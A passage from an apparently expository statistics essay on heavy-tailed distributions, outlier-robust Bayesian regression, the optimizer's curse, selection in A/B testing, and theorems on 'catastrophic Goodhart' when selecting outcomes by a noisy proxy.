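If w is the Cauchy density divided by the normal prior density, the normal density cancels and the estimate becomes the ordinary posterior mean under a Cauchy prior. A heavy-tailed prior can therefore represent a belief that exceptional ability is fairly common, or a greater concern about misjudging the people who have it.

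Only the three Cauchy models have 80% prediction intervals that include Clemente's later average. Two standard criteria for comparing models, however, slightly favour the normal priors. Pericchi and Perez take this as a failure of the criteria, but one exceptional player among 18 is too little evidence to establish the shape of the tail.

### The optimizer's curse

Clemente's early average was the highest of 18, which is a reason to suspect good luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem for anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen one tends to be too high, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen.

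Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of 0 and an estimate with a standard normal error. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks it can expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment grows to 1.54 for 10 options, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It is smaller when the true values are far apart, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. A correction published in 2007 changed some of their simulated figures but not this pattern.

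They propose correcting the bias by shrinking the estimates using a prior, which they call disciplined skepticism. Suppose the true values of 10 options and the errors in their estimates all come from a standard normal distribution. The highest estimate averages 2.18, but that option's true value averages only 1.09. The posterior mean is half the estimate, so it removes the bias exactly.

In this example, shrinkage halves every reading, which changes what the optimiser expects but not which option they choose, because the ranking stays the same. The choice can change if some estimates are less precise than others, or if the errors have heavy tails, as in the earlier Cauchy example, where a very high reading led to a lower estimate than a moderate one.

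### Whether selection needs a further correction

A classical statistician who reports only the best of ten results normally adjusts for having picked it. Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that a Bayesian doesn't need to, because the posterior is already based on all the data. It is the same whether the analyst chose the option in advance or because of its high score.

*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) shows this with a simulation of drug screening. Each run has ten drugs, with true effects drawn from a standard normal distribution and errors with variance 4. Senn picked a drug at random in 500 runs and the drug with the highest reading in another 500. The selected drugs had higher readings and higher true effects, but the line relating true effect to reading had nearly the same slope in both groups, 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the selected ones. The theoretical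 slope is 0.2, so a reading of 5 implies an expected true effect of 1 whether the drug was picked at random or for its high reading.

According to Senn, an analyst who writes down a fixed prior is claiming to know the exact distribution of true effects, which is like having already measured an enormous number of drugs with great precision. The other nine drugs in the experiment can add nothing to that knowledge, so it doesn't matter that the selected drug did better than they did.

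The analyst may not know how good this class of drugs is, so Senn adds a level to the prior. The class has an unknown average effect with variance 1 − γ², and the true effects of individual drugs vary around that average with variance γ². The total variance is still 1, so the prior for a single drug is unchanged, but the other drugs' readings now help the analyst estimate the class average.

In Senn's numerical example, the error variance is 0.5, the best drug has a reading of 3, and the other drugs have an average reading of 1. The table shows the expected true effect of the best drug.

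| Variance within the class, γ² | 5 drugs tested | 100 drugs tested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.08 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If γ² is 0, all drugs in the class are equally good and the best reading is just the luckiest, so with 100 drugs tested, the analyst ignores most of its lead. If γ² is 1, each drug is independent and the estimate is 2 however many the analyst tests. Between these extremes, the other drugs can lower the estimate or raise it slightly. The analyst could not work out which row of the table applies from a single drug's reading of 3, because all the rows imply the same distribution for one drug. Senn finds this dependence on the prior disturbing.

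Dawid's argument still holds in every row. For a given prior and set of readings, the formula gives the same estimate whether the analyst picked the drug for its high reading or for some other reason. The other readings matter because they contain information about the class.

The argument also requires the analyst to use all the relevant data or to model how some of it went missing. In the 2013 article *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn imagines someone who takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them at random into ten groups of 20, and reports only the highest group average. All ten averages estimate the same true value, so a Bayesian who sees only the highest must allow for the selection. García Rasines gives a similar example about university admissions in *Selective Inference*. The ordinary posterior is appropriate for judging an individual admitted student's ability. But estimating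 the average ability at the students' school from only the admitted students' grades requires a correction for the missing low grades.

In a comment on Senn's 2013 article, Dawid warned that selection still matters for Bayesians, because picking a quantity by some kind of optimisation can enormously increase the answer's sensitivity to the prior. A flat prior is the extreme case. It does not shrink the readings at all, so the full optimizer's curse remains even though the analyst has followed Bayes' theorem. This sensitivity also matters in the dispute over whether Bayesian updating defeats Goodhart's law.

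### Website experiments with heavy-tailed effects

Technology companies run thousands of A/B tests, which provide enough data to estimate the prior. In these tests, randomly chosen users see a changed version of a product, and the company keeps the changes that seem to work. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies such tests at Microsoft's search engine Bing. The 2018 draft covers 1,466 experiments, averaging about 19 million users each. The main outcome is the success rate, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted.

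Most changes had almost no measurable effect. The middle half of the measured effects spanned only 0.036 percentage points, and the average standard error was 0.029. But the largest measured improvement was 1.525%, more than 50 times the average standard error. Azevedo and colleagues modelled the errors as normal and the true effects as following a Student t distribution with an estimated 1.15 degrees of freedom, which is close to a Cauchy distribution. With a prior this heavy-tailed and normal errors, the analyst should believe a sufficiently extreme measurement.

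The next table applies this to a single test, using the settings from *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019). The prior has 1.31 degrees of freedom and the standard error is 0.0224%. The last column instead uses a normal prior with roughly the mean and variance that the Bing data imply.

| Measured improvement | Standard errors from zero | Expected true improvement, t prior | Expected true improvement, normal prior |
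|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | 0.47 | 0.000% | 0.003% |
| 0.054% | 2.39 | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 3.61 | 0.050% | 0.031% |
| 0.224% | 10 | 0.219% | 0.088% |

The normal prior shrinks every result by about 60%. The t prior shrinks a result of 2.39 standard errors by more than 80%, even though that result would pass the usual test of statistical significance. It shrinks a result of 10 standard errors by only about 2%. An analyst who wrongly assumed a normal prior would therefore overestimate ordinary successes and underestimate exceptional ones.

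The tail also affects how large the tests should be. A test with n users can reliably detect effects larger than some multiple of 1/√n. If the true effects have α degrees of freedom, the expected gain from finding effects above that threshold grows as n^((α − 1)/2). When α is below 3, the exponent is below 1, so each additional user adds less than the previous one. A company would then gain more by testing more ideas on fewer users each. *The inequality of A/B testing* cites a finding that the best 2% of Bing's ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains.

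These conclusions depend on attributing the heavy tail to the true effects. The data show only the distribution of U, and if X is assumed to be normal, extreme readings can come only from V. Azevedo and colleagues acknowledge that if they did not know the error distribution, they would need more data or further assumptions to recover the distribution of true effects. They also warn that a few faulty experiments could make normally distributed effects look heavy-tailed, so they removed tests with signs of technical problems, such as suspiciously different group sizes.

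Even a few misconfigured tests could make an extreme result almost worthless as evidence of a real improvement, as in the earlier website example. So Bing's most extreme results are good evidence only if the checks removed nearly all the faulty tests.

A large percentage improvement from a sound but small test may be a weak result. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) describes eight large replications of website changes with reported benefits. All eight estimates were substantially smaller than the earlier claims. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction. These results are compatible with heavy-tailed true effects. In a test with a standard error of 5%, an improvement of 12% is only 2.4 standard errors from zero, and if most true effects are tiny, nearly all of that improvement is probably luck.

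## Regression with outliers: what happens with several unknowns

Most of the rejection theorems described so far assume that the analyst knows how large ordinary errors are. Usually the analyst has to estimate this scale from the same readings, so a far-off reading has two possible explanations. It may contain one unusually large error, or errors may be larger in general, in which case the reading is less unusual than it looked and all the other readings are less precise. Under Student t errors, the second explanation never disappears completely, however far away the reading is.

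### Partial rejection when the scale is unknown

Write each error as σX, where σ is the unknown scale and X has a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. A large error u has density (1/σ) × f(u/σ), and f falls as the power −(ν + 1), so

(1/σ) × f(u/σ) ÷ f(u) → (1/σ) × σ^(ν + 1) = σ^ν

Doubling the scale therefore makes a huge error about 2^ν times more likely, whether the error is 100 or 100,000. The reading remains evidence for a larger scale, but that evidence stops getting stronger as the error grows. This explains the factor σ^ν in Andrade and O'Hagan's result for a single reading with a known centre, where the posterior density of the scale tends to σ^ν × p(σ), rescaled to integrate to 1. Here p is the prior density, whose right tail must be thin enough that the average of σ^(ν + δ) is finite for some small δ > 0. If other readings agree with the prior, p also includes their likelihood.

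Their example has readings of 1, 2, 2 and 4 around a known centre of 0, and a fifth reading that moves outwards. The unknown is the standard deviation of the errors, with a prior mean of 2. Under t errors with 4 degrees of freedom, the first four readings give an estimate of 2.69. As the fifth reading grows, the estimate rises towards a limit of 4.76. Under normal errors it keeps rising, and reaches about 35 when the fifth reading is 100. Partial rejection is much better than none, but one bad reading can still raise the estimate by more than three quarters.

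If the prior for the scale has the heavier tail, the analyst partially rejects the prior instead. A prior that falls as σ^(−c) then contributes only that factor to the posterior.

### How many outliers a t model can reject

In a linear regression, the true value depends on quantities that the analyst knows. For a single known quantity z, such as the floor area of a house, the model is

U = a + bz + σX

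The unknowns are the intercept a, the slope b and the scale σ. (a and b are called coefficients.) The factor σ^ν appears here too. Gagnon proved that when m outliers move away from the rest, the posterior for all the unknowns approaches

prior × σ^(νm) × likelihood of the other readings

rescaled to have a total probability of one. The outliers' values have dropped out, so they no longer pull the line towards themselves. They still raise the estimate of σ, which widens the intervals for the coefficients.

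The theorem holds only if there are few enough outliers. At very large values of σ, every good reading contributes a factor of about 1/σ to the likelihood, while every outlier contributes σ^ν. One outlier therefore cancels the evidence of ν good readings against a very large scale. If there are too many outliers, the posterior for σ shifts to larger values as they move further out. The outliers then look like ordinary readings and influence the line again.

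Gagnon's condition is that outliers make up less than 1/(ν + 1) of the sample. The limit is half the sample with ν = 1 degree of freedom, a fifth with 4, and an eleventh with 10. But when the scale was known and the readings had equally heavy tails, only the number of readings in each group mattered, so any minority group was rejected.

A numerical experiment suggests that the condition is more or less necessary. Gagnon generated 20 readings around a line with a slope of 1 and raised the last few together. With 10 degrees of freedom, the t model rejected a single outlier. With two outliers, which make up 10% of the sample and are just over the limit, the estimated slope no longer stabilized in the same way. With three, it rose much as it did under normal errors.

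Andrade and O'Hagan suggested that, in the pure scale problem, a model with identical t distributions rejects any minority of outliers if the prior is uninformative, but their own theorem seems to require the stricter condition. With ten readings, three of them outliers, and 4 degrees of freedom, the limiting density would contain σ^12 from the outliers and only σ^(−7) from the other seven readings, so its integral would be infinite.

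### Tails heavy enough to leave no trace

If the error density were proportional to 1/x, an outlier would not affect the estimate of the scale σ, because (1/σ) × 1/(x/σ) = 1/x, which does not depend on σ. But the total probability would be infinite. Alain Desgagné found in 2015 that dividing the density by a power of log x can make the total finite, while σ still cancels in the limit of large x. Gagnon, Desgagné and Bédard extended the idea to regression in *A New Bayesian Approach to Robustness Against Outliers in Linear Regression* (2019). They use the log-Pareto-tailed normal distribution, which is identical to the standard normal over a central range that the analyst chooses, such as the middle 95%. Outside that range, the density falls as 1/(x × (log x)^θ), where θ is greater than 1 and depends on the chosen range.

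With these errors, the posterior for the coefficients and the scale converges to the posterior without the outliers. For n readings and p coefficients, the theorem allows up to n/2 − (p − 1/2) outliers, which is nearly half the readings in a large sample. The limit falls as p grows because extra coefficients make the regression line more flexible. In the simplest case, a straight line can always pass through an outlier and one good reading, so that good reading doesn't count against the outlier.

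The main example is a simulated sample of 50 house prices, in thousands of dollars. Three are outliers, which represent a damaged house, a data entry error and an eco-friendly house.

| Effect on price | True value | Normal errors, all houses | Normal errors, no outliers | Log-Pareto tails, all houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per $1,000 of average value in the area | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Per square metre of living area | 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
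| Per square metre of land | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Scale of the errors, σ | 40 | 96.5 | 43.1 | 47.9 |

With normal errors, three outliers among the 50 houses more than double the estimated scale. With log-Pareto tails, the results are close to those from deleting the three houses. These results aren't always closer to the truth. The land coefficient is too low in both cases because the other 47 houses happen to give a low estimate.

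Convergence to the limit can be very slow. The next table shows how many times more likely an error becomes when the scale doubles from 1 to 2. A value of 1 means the error provides no evidence about which scale is correct.

| Size of the error | t, 4 degrees of freedom | Cauchy | Log-Pareto tails, 95% normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 16 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
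| Limit | 16 | 2 | 1 |

At an error of 10, the model that leaves no trace in the limit still leaves a larger trace than the Cauchy. Its trace becomes smaller than the Cauchy's only at an error of nearly 100, and its factor is still 1.2 at an error of a million.

### How the simpler proof works

Gagnon's 2025 proof covers both kinds of tail. Like the short proof for one reading and a normal prior, it splits the possible values into two regions. In the first, at every point where there is a reading, the line is less than half as far from zero as the outliers are. Each outlier's density ratio then stays below a bound that depends only on σ, so the analyst can take the limit inside the integral.

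In the second region, the coefficients are huge. The usual normal prior makes this unlikely unless σ is very large, because the prior's width is proportional to σ. After averaging over σ, this region's contribution falls at least as fast as the outliers' distance to the power −n. Dividing by the densities of m outliers multiplies it by the distance to the power m(ν + 1). The product goes to zero if n is greater than m(ν + 1), the same limit on the share of outliers as before.

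The thin-tailed priors keep the proof short, but they also make it hard for the data to correct a bad prior. Gagnon acknowledges this risk and assumes that the prior doesn't conflict with the good readings.

### Outliers with no weight at all

Statisticians outside the Bayesian tradition often fit regressions by choosing the coefficients that minimise a total penalty on the errors. In ordinary least squares, the penalty is the square of the error. Robust methods use penalties that grow more slowly. One of the most popular, Tukey's biweight, stops growing once an error exceeds about 4.7 times the scale, so readings beyond that point have no weight.

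*Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (Gagnon and Desgagné, 2026) treats each penalty as the negative logarithm of an error density. Least squares then corresponds to normal errors, and Tukey's biweight corresponds to a density with constant tails, which cannot be a probability density because its integral would be infinite. A conventional Bayesian model can therefore give an outlier a weight that tends to zero, but never exactly zero.

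The difference can matter with real data. One of their two examples is an experiment that recorded how long rats took to pass through a box after different numbers of electric shocks. Several readings lie off the main trend, but not very far. Ordinary least squares gives a slope of about −0.61, and Tukey's biweight gives about −0.41, which fits most of the readings better. The outliers still noticeably influence the line from log-Pareto tails. Surprisingly, Student t models with about 1 degree of freedom agree with Tukey's biweight. Part of the reason may be that log-Pareto tails have an advantage over the Cauchy only at enormous distances, as the table of scale factors above shows. Gagnon and Desgagné also point to the shape of the log-Pareto density, which drops quickly just outside its normal centre.

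Their solution is a generalised form of Bayesian updating, in which the posterior is proportional to

prior × e^(−w × total penalty)

The number w adjusts the width of the posterior so that its intervals are meaningful. This posterior provably ignores distant outliers and concentrates on the right coefficients in large samples. For the rats, it gives nearly the same line as Tukey's method.

However, the analyst has to estimate σ separately first. If σ were one of the unknowns, the analyst could make it almost zero, and nearly every reading would count as an outlier. The penalty for each outlier would stay fixed, while the factor 1/σ for each reading would grow without limit. The method therefore avoids the choice between one large error and a larger scale for every reading, but doesn't resolve it within the posterior.

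### When the prior for a coefficient is wrong

An analyst may also have prior information about the coefficients, perhaps from an earlier study. Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, examines what happens when this information conflicts with data that the analyst trusts. A coefficient's prior can cause such a conflict if its centre is far from the truth, or if its centre is only moderately wrong but its width is much too small.

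Heavy tails work well in the first case. Suppose the scale is known, the prior carries as much information as the data, and the prior's centre is 10 standard errors from the estimate the data alone would give. A normal prior moves the estimate by 5 standard errors, a t prior with 4 degrees of freedom by about 0.5, and a log-Pareto-tailed prior by about 0.3.

When the scale σ is unknown, a rejected t prior leaves the same factor σ^ν as a rejected reading, because the prior's width is proportional to σ. In Gagnon's simulation with 100 readings, this factor raises the estimated error variance by only about 4%. The log-Pareto-tailed prior has no influence in the limit, but it has the most influence of the heavy-tailed priors at intermediate distances, where it isn't clear whether there is a conflict.

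Neither of these priors protects against overconfidence. As its width shrinks towards zero, any proper prior of fixed shape puts almost all its probability next to its centre, so the posterior concentrates there too unless the data rule that value out completely. Suppose a t prior with 4 degrees of freedom is centred five standard errors from the data. The posterior lies mostly near the data if the prior's width is one standard error, but mostly near the prior's centre once that width is below roughly a tenth of a standard error.

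Gagnon therefore proposes a prior that is normal in the middle and constant outside, similar to Tukey's biweight. This prior handles both kinds of conflict. Its total probability is infinite, so the analyst needs at least as many readings as coefficients to get a valid posterior. When rejected, the prior leaves a factor of 1/σ, which slightly lowers the estimated scale instead of raising it. The analyst could correct this by adjusting the prior for σ, but would need to know in advance how many priors were wrong, and Gagnon advises against it.

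### Tails that depend on direction

With several unknowns, a conflict between the prior and the data has a direction as well as a size. Suppose an analyst observes one reading u = a + b + X, with a Cauchy prior for a, a normal prior for b and a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom for the error X. If u is very large, the most likely explanation is a large a, because the Cauchy has the heaviest tail of the three. The analyst then accepts the reading as information about a, while the posterior for b returns to its prior.

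The tails of a joint distribution can also differ by direction when each unknown has the same distribution on its own. These two densities both describe a pair of Cauchy variables, x and y:

- independent: proportional to 1/[(1 + x²)(1 + y²)]
- joint (the bivariate t with 1 degree of freedom): proportional to 1/(1 + x² + y²)^(3/2)

The independent density falls as the distance to the power −2 when only x is large, and as the power −4 when x and y are equally large, because two rare events then have to happen together. The joint density falls as the power −3 in every direction. Its two variables share a random variance, so a large value of one makes a large value of the other more likely.

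Suppose an instrument measures two quantities, both with standard normal priors, and the readings are 1 and 20. If the errors follow the independent density, the estimates are 0.45 and 0.10. The analyst rejects the second reading and uses the first as usual. If the errors follow the joint density, the estimates are 0.01 and 0.15. The error of about 20 in the second reading implies that the instrument was working badly, so the analyst also disregards the first, even though a reading of 1 is unremarkable.

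The outcome can even reverse with the direction of the conflict. Suppose the true values follow the independent density and the errors follow the joint one. If the readings are 1,000 and 0, the prior has the heavier tail in that direction (power −2, against −3 for the errors), so the analyst believes them. If both readings are 1,000, the prior has the lighter tail (−4 against −3), so the analyst rejects both. This is reasonable if the two quantities are unrelated but a fault in the instrument affects both measurements, because two extreme readings at once then look like a fault.

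According to Andrade and O'Hagan, Le and O'Hagan (1994, 1998) extended the theory to two dimensions and proposed distributions whose tails fall at different rates in different directions. The theory is less developed for regression coefficients with a general pattern of dependence. Gagnon's results on conflicting priors assume that the coefficients are independent given σ, so each coefficient can be analyzed separately.

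### Models the theory does not cover

In 2012 O'Hagan and Pericchi cited proofs for models with one unknown centre, many centres, and both centres and scales. They warned that these results did not begin to address the complexity of the models Bayesian statisticians routinely use.

Linear regression was part of that gap, which statisticians have since largely closed. According to Gagnon and Desgagné, results now also exist for generalised linear models (regressions for outcomes such as counts), survival times, regressions with several outcomes at once, and the Student t process, a model of unknown curves.

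Their list contains no general result for hierarchical models, in which the analyst also estimates the distribution of the true values. The earlier examples of baseball players and classes of drugs both need such a model. O'Hagan worked through some simple cases in 1988 and 1990, but the general problem has an unknown scale at each level. If one player's average is far from the rest, that player may have been lucky or may be exceptional. The analyst may also have underestimated how much luck affects all the averages, or how much players differ in ability.

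## Selecting outcomes by a noisy proxy: the 2023 theorems beside Dawid's

In 2023 Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas studied how E[V | U ≥ t], the expected true value of outcomes that score at least t, changes as the threshold t rises. The answer depends on the tail of the error, as in Dawid's theorem, and much of it follows from the statisticians' results by averaging.

### The two theorems

The first proofs appeared in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical appendix to a May 2023 post. Kwa and colleagues restated them in 2024 as Theorems 5 and 6. Both theorems assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

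Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It has two further conditions:

1. X is subexponential, so a large sum of two independent errors almost always comes from one large error.
2. V has a sufficiently thinner tail than X. For some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows. In the limit, an optimiser who accepts only outcomes that score at least t gets no more true value, on average, than one who picks at random. Kwa and Thomas call this catastrophic Goodhart.

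"Catastrophic" here means that the whole gain disappears, not that selection does harm. If the error X is independent of V and takes the value x, the condition U ≥ t only requires V to be at least t − x, which can't lower the expected value of V. This holds for every x, so the selected outcomes are never worse on average than random ones. They can be worse if V and X are dependent.

Theorem 6 covers errors with very thin tails, such as normal errors. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0 and V has no upper limit, then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit. The ratio condition means that the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, and without large jumps.

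Kwa and colleagues suggest that selection by a threshold could describe a satisficing agent, which picks at random among the actions that are good enough by its own measure.

### From one reading to a threshold

The outcomes that pass the threshold have many different scores. Each score u has its own posterior mean, E[V | U = u], and the expected true value of the whole group is the average of these posterior means, weighted by how common each score is. With p for the density of U,

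E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ E[V | U = u] × p(u) du ÷ ∫ p(u) du

where both integrals run from t to infinity.

Suppose the posterior mean tends to the prior mean, E[V], as the score grows, as it does for a normal prior and a Cauchy error. Beyond some score, every posterior mean is within 0.01 of E[V], so the average over all higher scores is too. The same holds for any margin, so the selected mean also tends to E[V]. Similarly, if the posterior mean grows without limit, so does the selected mean.

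If V is normal with mean 0 and variance τ², Tweedie's formula makes the average easy to calculate. The formula gives E[V | U = u] × p(u) = −τ² × p′(u), where p′ is the slope of p, and integrating this from t to infinity leaves τ² × p(t). Therefore

E[V | U ≥ t] = τ² × p(t)/P(U ≥ t)

The fraction is the proxy's hazard rate at t, which falls to zero for a power-law tail and grows without limit for a normal tail. So when true values are normal and the tails are reasonably smooth, this formula gives the outcomes of both theorems.

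The table applies it to a standard normal V. The second column repeats the posterior means for a single reading from the first section.

| Score or threshold t | E[V given U = t], Cauchy error | E[V given U ≥ t], Cauchy error | E[V given U ≥ t], normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 2.68 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 5.10 |

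With a Cauchy error, the posterior mean is highest at a score between 2 and 3, but the mean of the selected outcomes is highest with a threshold between 1 and 2. The best threshold is lower because selection also includes all the scores above it, and very high scores are less credible. For a large threshold t, the selected mean is about 1/t, half the posterior mean at a score of exactly t.

The averaging argument works in only one direction. Suppose the true value V is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the error is a whole number with a power-law tail. A score of 100.1 then means V is exactly 0.1, and a score of 100.9 means it is 0.9, so the posterior mean does not converge as the score grows. But an optimiser who accepts every score above a threshold such as 100 gets values from the whole range about equally often, so the selected mean tends to 0.5, the mean without selection, as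 the threshold rises. Selecting for high scores is therefore useless, even though each score determines V exactly. Theorem 5 covers this example, but Dawid's theorem doesn't, because a whole-number error has no density.

### The four-region proof

Selecting on U ≥ t multiplies the prior density at v by Q(v) = P(X > t − v)/P(X > t) and then rescales it. Kwa and Thomas choose a cut-off h that grows slowly with t and divide the possible true values into four regions. Values below −h were already rare, and selection makes them rarer. Between −h and h, the error's tail is so flat that Q is almost 1. For example, if P(X > x) falls as 1/x², t is 10,000 and h is 100, Q stays between 0.98 and 1.02. Between h and t − h, both V and X would have to be fairly large for U to reach t, which is unlikely when the error is subexponential. Above t − h, V reaches the threshold almost by itself, which is so much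 rarer than X doing so that these values, though huge, add nothing to the mean in the limit. That leaves the region around zero, where V has nearly its original distribution.

Desgagné and Angers divided the line in much the same way in 2007. They use the ratio of densities f(u − v)/f(u) instead of Q, and cut the line at −h, h, u/2 and u − h, with h fixed instead of growing. The proofs are probably similar because a proof has to deal with each way a large sum can arise.

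### Why the tails must differ by more than one power

We can compare the conditions directly when both tails follow power laws. If P(X > t) falls as t^(−d) and P(V > t) as t^(−d′), the densities fall as t^(−(d + 1)) and t^(−(d′ + 1)), so their credences are d + 1 and d′ + 1.

Desgagné and Angers require v × g(v)/f(v) to tend to 0 for the posterior mean to converge. This quantity behaves like v^(1 − (d′ − d)). The quantity in Theorem 5 behaves like t^(p − (d′ − d)) for some p above 1. Both conditions therefore come down to

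d′ > d + 1

The extra 1 is there for the same reason as with a single reading. The chance that the true value produced a score above t falls as t^(−(d′ − d)), but in those cases V is at least roughly as large as t. Their contribution to the mean therefore vanishes as t grows only if that chance falls faster than 1/t.

The next table compares d′ = 2.5 with d′ = 4 in an example where V and X both follow power laws starting at 1, with d = 2 for the error. V counts as responsible if it exceeds half the threshold.

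| Threshold t | V responsible, d′ = 2.5 | Expected V, d′ = 2.5 | V responsible, d′ = 4 | Expected V, d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 1.67 | – | 1.33 |
| 10 | 29% | 4.9 | 2% | 1.55 |
| 100 | 9% | 16.6 | 0.01% | 1.35 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 167 | 0.000001% | 1.33 |

With d′ = 2.5, the error causes nearly every extreme score. An analyst who sees one such score rejects it, in the sense that the posterior distribution tends to the prior. The expected true value of the selected outcomes still grows with the threshold t, as about 1.67 × √t. At a threshold of 10,000, about 99% of the accepted outcomes have ordinary true values, and the median true value among all accepted outcomes is about 1.3, close to the median without selection. The other 1% have true values in the thousands, which raises the mean to 167.

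In this case, selection works very well for an optimiser who can collect many outcomes and add up their values, but one who needs a single good outcome will almost certainly be disappointed. Even the mean value is less than 2% of the score that the outcome had to reach.

With d′ = 4, some selection still helps. The expected true value rises from 1.33 to a peak of about 1.67 at a threshold near 5, then falls back. At a threshold of 100, the optimiser discards more than 9,700 outcomes for each one accepted and gains only 0.02. Theorem 5 describes the end of this decline but doesn't give the location of the peak, which is the most useful information for choosing a threshold.

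If d′ = d + 1, neither condition holds, and the selected mean tends to a finite limit above the original mean. For this family of power laws, that limit is twice the original mean. If the error is Cauchy and the true value has a t-distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, as in the section on Dawid's theorem, the posterior mean tends to π instead of 0, so the selected mean does too.

The two conditions differ very close to the boundary. If V's tail is thinner than X's by a factor of t × log t, Desgagné and Angers's condition holds but Theorem 5's does not, because no power p above 1 is small enough. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* mentions in a footnote that its proof needs slightly less than the stated condition.

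### Errors with very thin tails

The proof of Theorem 6 is much shorter. It compares true values below some level c with true values above c + 1 and shows that selection eventually favours the higher group, however rare it was at first.

Suppose the error is standard normal and V exceeds 11 only once in a million outcomes. To pass a threshold of 30, an outcome with V below 10 needs an error above 20, while for an outcome with V above 11, an error of 19 is enough. An error above 19 is about 300 million times more likely than one above 20. So even though high values are rare, accepted outcomes with V above 11 outnumber those with V below 10 by at least 300 to 1. The same argument works for any level c if the threshold is high enough. Since V has no upper limit, the mean of V among accepted outcomes eventually passes every level as the threshold rises.

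This is the counterpart of O'Hagan's 1979 result that, with normal errors, the posterior mean of an unbounded V grows without limit. The selected mean is an average of these posterior means, so it grows without limit too. Theorem 6 extends this conclusion to all errors whose tails fall fast enough, including bounded errors. Kwa and Thomas acknowledge that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already obtained it for normal and bounded errors in work on reward models.

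An increase without limit can still be very slow. In the earlier example, where the true value had much thinner tails than its normal error, a reading of 1,010 corresponded to a true value of about 10. Theorem 6 applies there, but nearly all of each increase in the score is error.

Neither theorem covers exponential errors. For these, P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) stays at a constant below 1, so the error is neither subexponential nor thin-tailed enough for Theorem 6. With a standard normal V and a double-exponential error of rate a, the posterior mean tends to a. By the averaging argument, the selected mean does too, so the gain from selection levels off at a as the threshold rises.

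The condition about jumps is also necessary. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* warns that if an error's tail falls in very uneven steps, the selected mean may have no limit. Suppose the true value V is standard normal and the error X can only be 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with probabilities that fall roughly as e^(−x²/12). At a threshold of 1,024, the most likely way to pass is with an error of 1,024 and any positive true value, so the selected mean is about 0.8. At a threshold of 1,536, an error of 2,048 is so rare that the most likely way to pass is with an error of 1,024 and a true value of 512. As the threshold rises, the selected mean repeatedly grows and falls back, even though the error's tail is about as thin as a normal one.

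### Choosing the best of N

An optimiser may generate N outcomes and keep the one with the highest score, without setting a threshold. By Dawid's argument about selection, a winner that scored u still has an expected true value of E[V | U = u]. The winner's expected true value is therefore the posterior mean averaged over the possible winning scores. If the posterior mean tends to E[V] as u grows, this average also tends to E[V] as N grows.

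Kwa and colleagues tested this by simulation, with N from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials at each setting. They drew the true value V from a normal distribution or a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 2. The errors came from a normal, a lognormal, a t distribution with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, or a Lévy distribution, which is so heavy-tailed that it has no mean. All the errors except the Lévy ones, which can't be scaled this way, had a standard deviation of 1, so most of the variation in ordinary scores came from V.

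The winner's true value rose steadily with N when the errors were normal, but selection hardly helped at any N when they were Lévy. Pairing the lognormal and t errors with the two distributions for V gave six combinations. In five of them, the winner's true value rose at first, then began to fall at some N between 100 and 1,000.

The sixth combination had t-distributed errors with 5 degrees of freedom and t-distributed true values with 10. Kwa and colleagues put its peak at around N = 100,000, although that is beyond the largest N they list. A late peak makes sense because the true value has the larger spread, and the error's heavier tail overtakes the true value's only at a level that each reaches about once in 300,000 draws.

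They describe the results as consistent with the two theorems, but one of the five declining cases doesn't meet the conditions of Theorem 5. A lognormal tail eventually falls faster than any power law, so a t-distributed true value has a heavier tail than a lognormal error. If we swap the roles of V and X in the theorem, the expected error returns to its original mean, and the winner's true value must eventually grow without limit. For a standard lognormal scaled to their settings, this recovery would begin only when N exceeds about 10⁴⁰. The simulated decline is therefore temporary under the limit theorem, but no optimiser could ever reach the point where it ends.

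### What each side proves

For errors with a smooth, regular density, Theorem 5 adds little to the 2007 result of Desgagné and Angers. Their theorem gives the limit of the posterior mean, and the averaging step turns that limit into a result about selection. However, neither theorem covers every case the other does.

The statisticians' results describe the whole posterior at each reading, not just an average over many readings. The theorem of Desgagné and Angers also covers several sources of information and the expected value of other functions of V, such as its square. For the square, the exponents of power-law tails must differ by more than 2 instead of 1. By the averaging argument, all of these conclusions about a single reading also hold for selection by a threshold.

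Kwa and Thomas's conditions concern only the probabilities of exceeding a threshold, so the error doesn't need to have a density. This makes the theorems less sensitive to irregularities in the error, such as the whole-number errors above. Theorem 6 also allows V to have any distribution with a finite mean and no upper limit.

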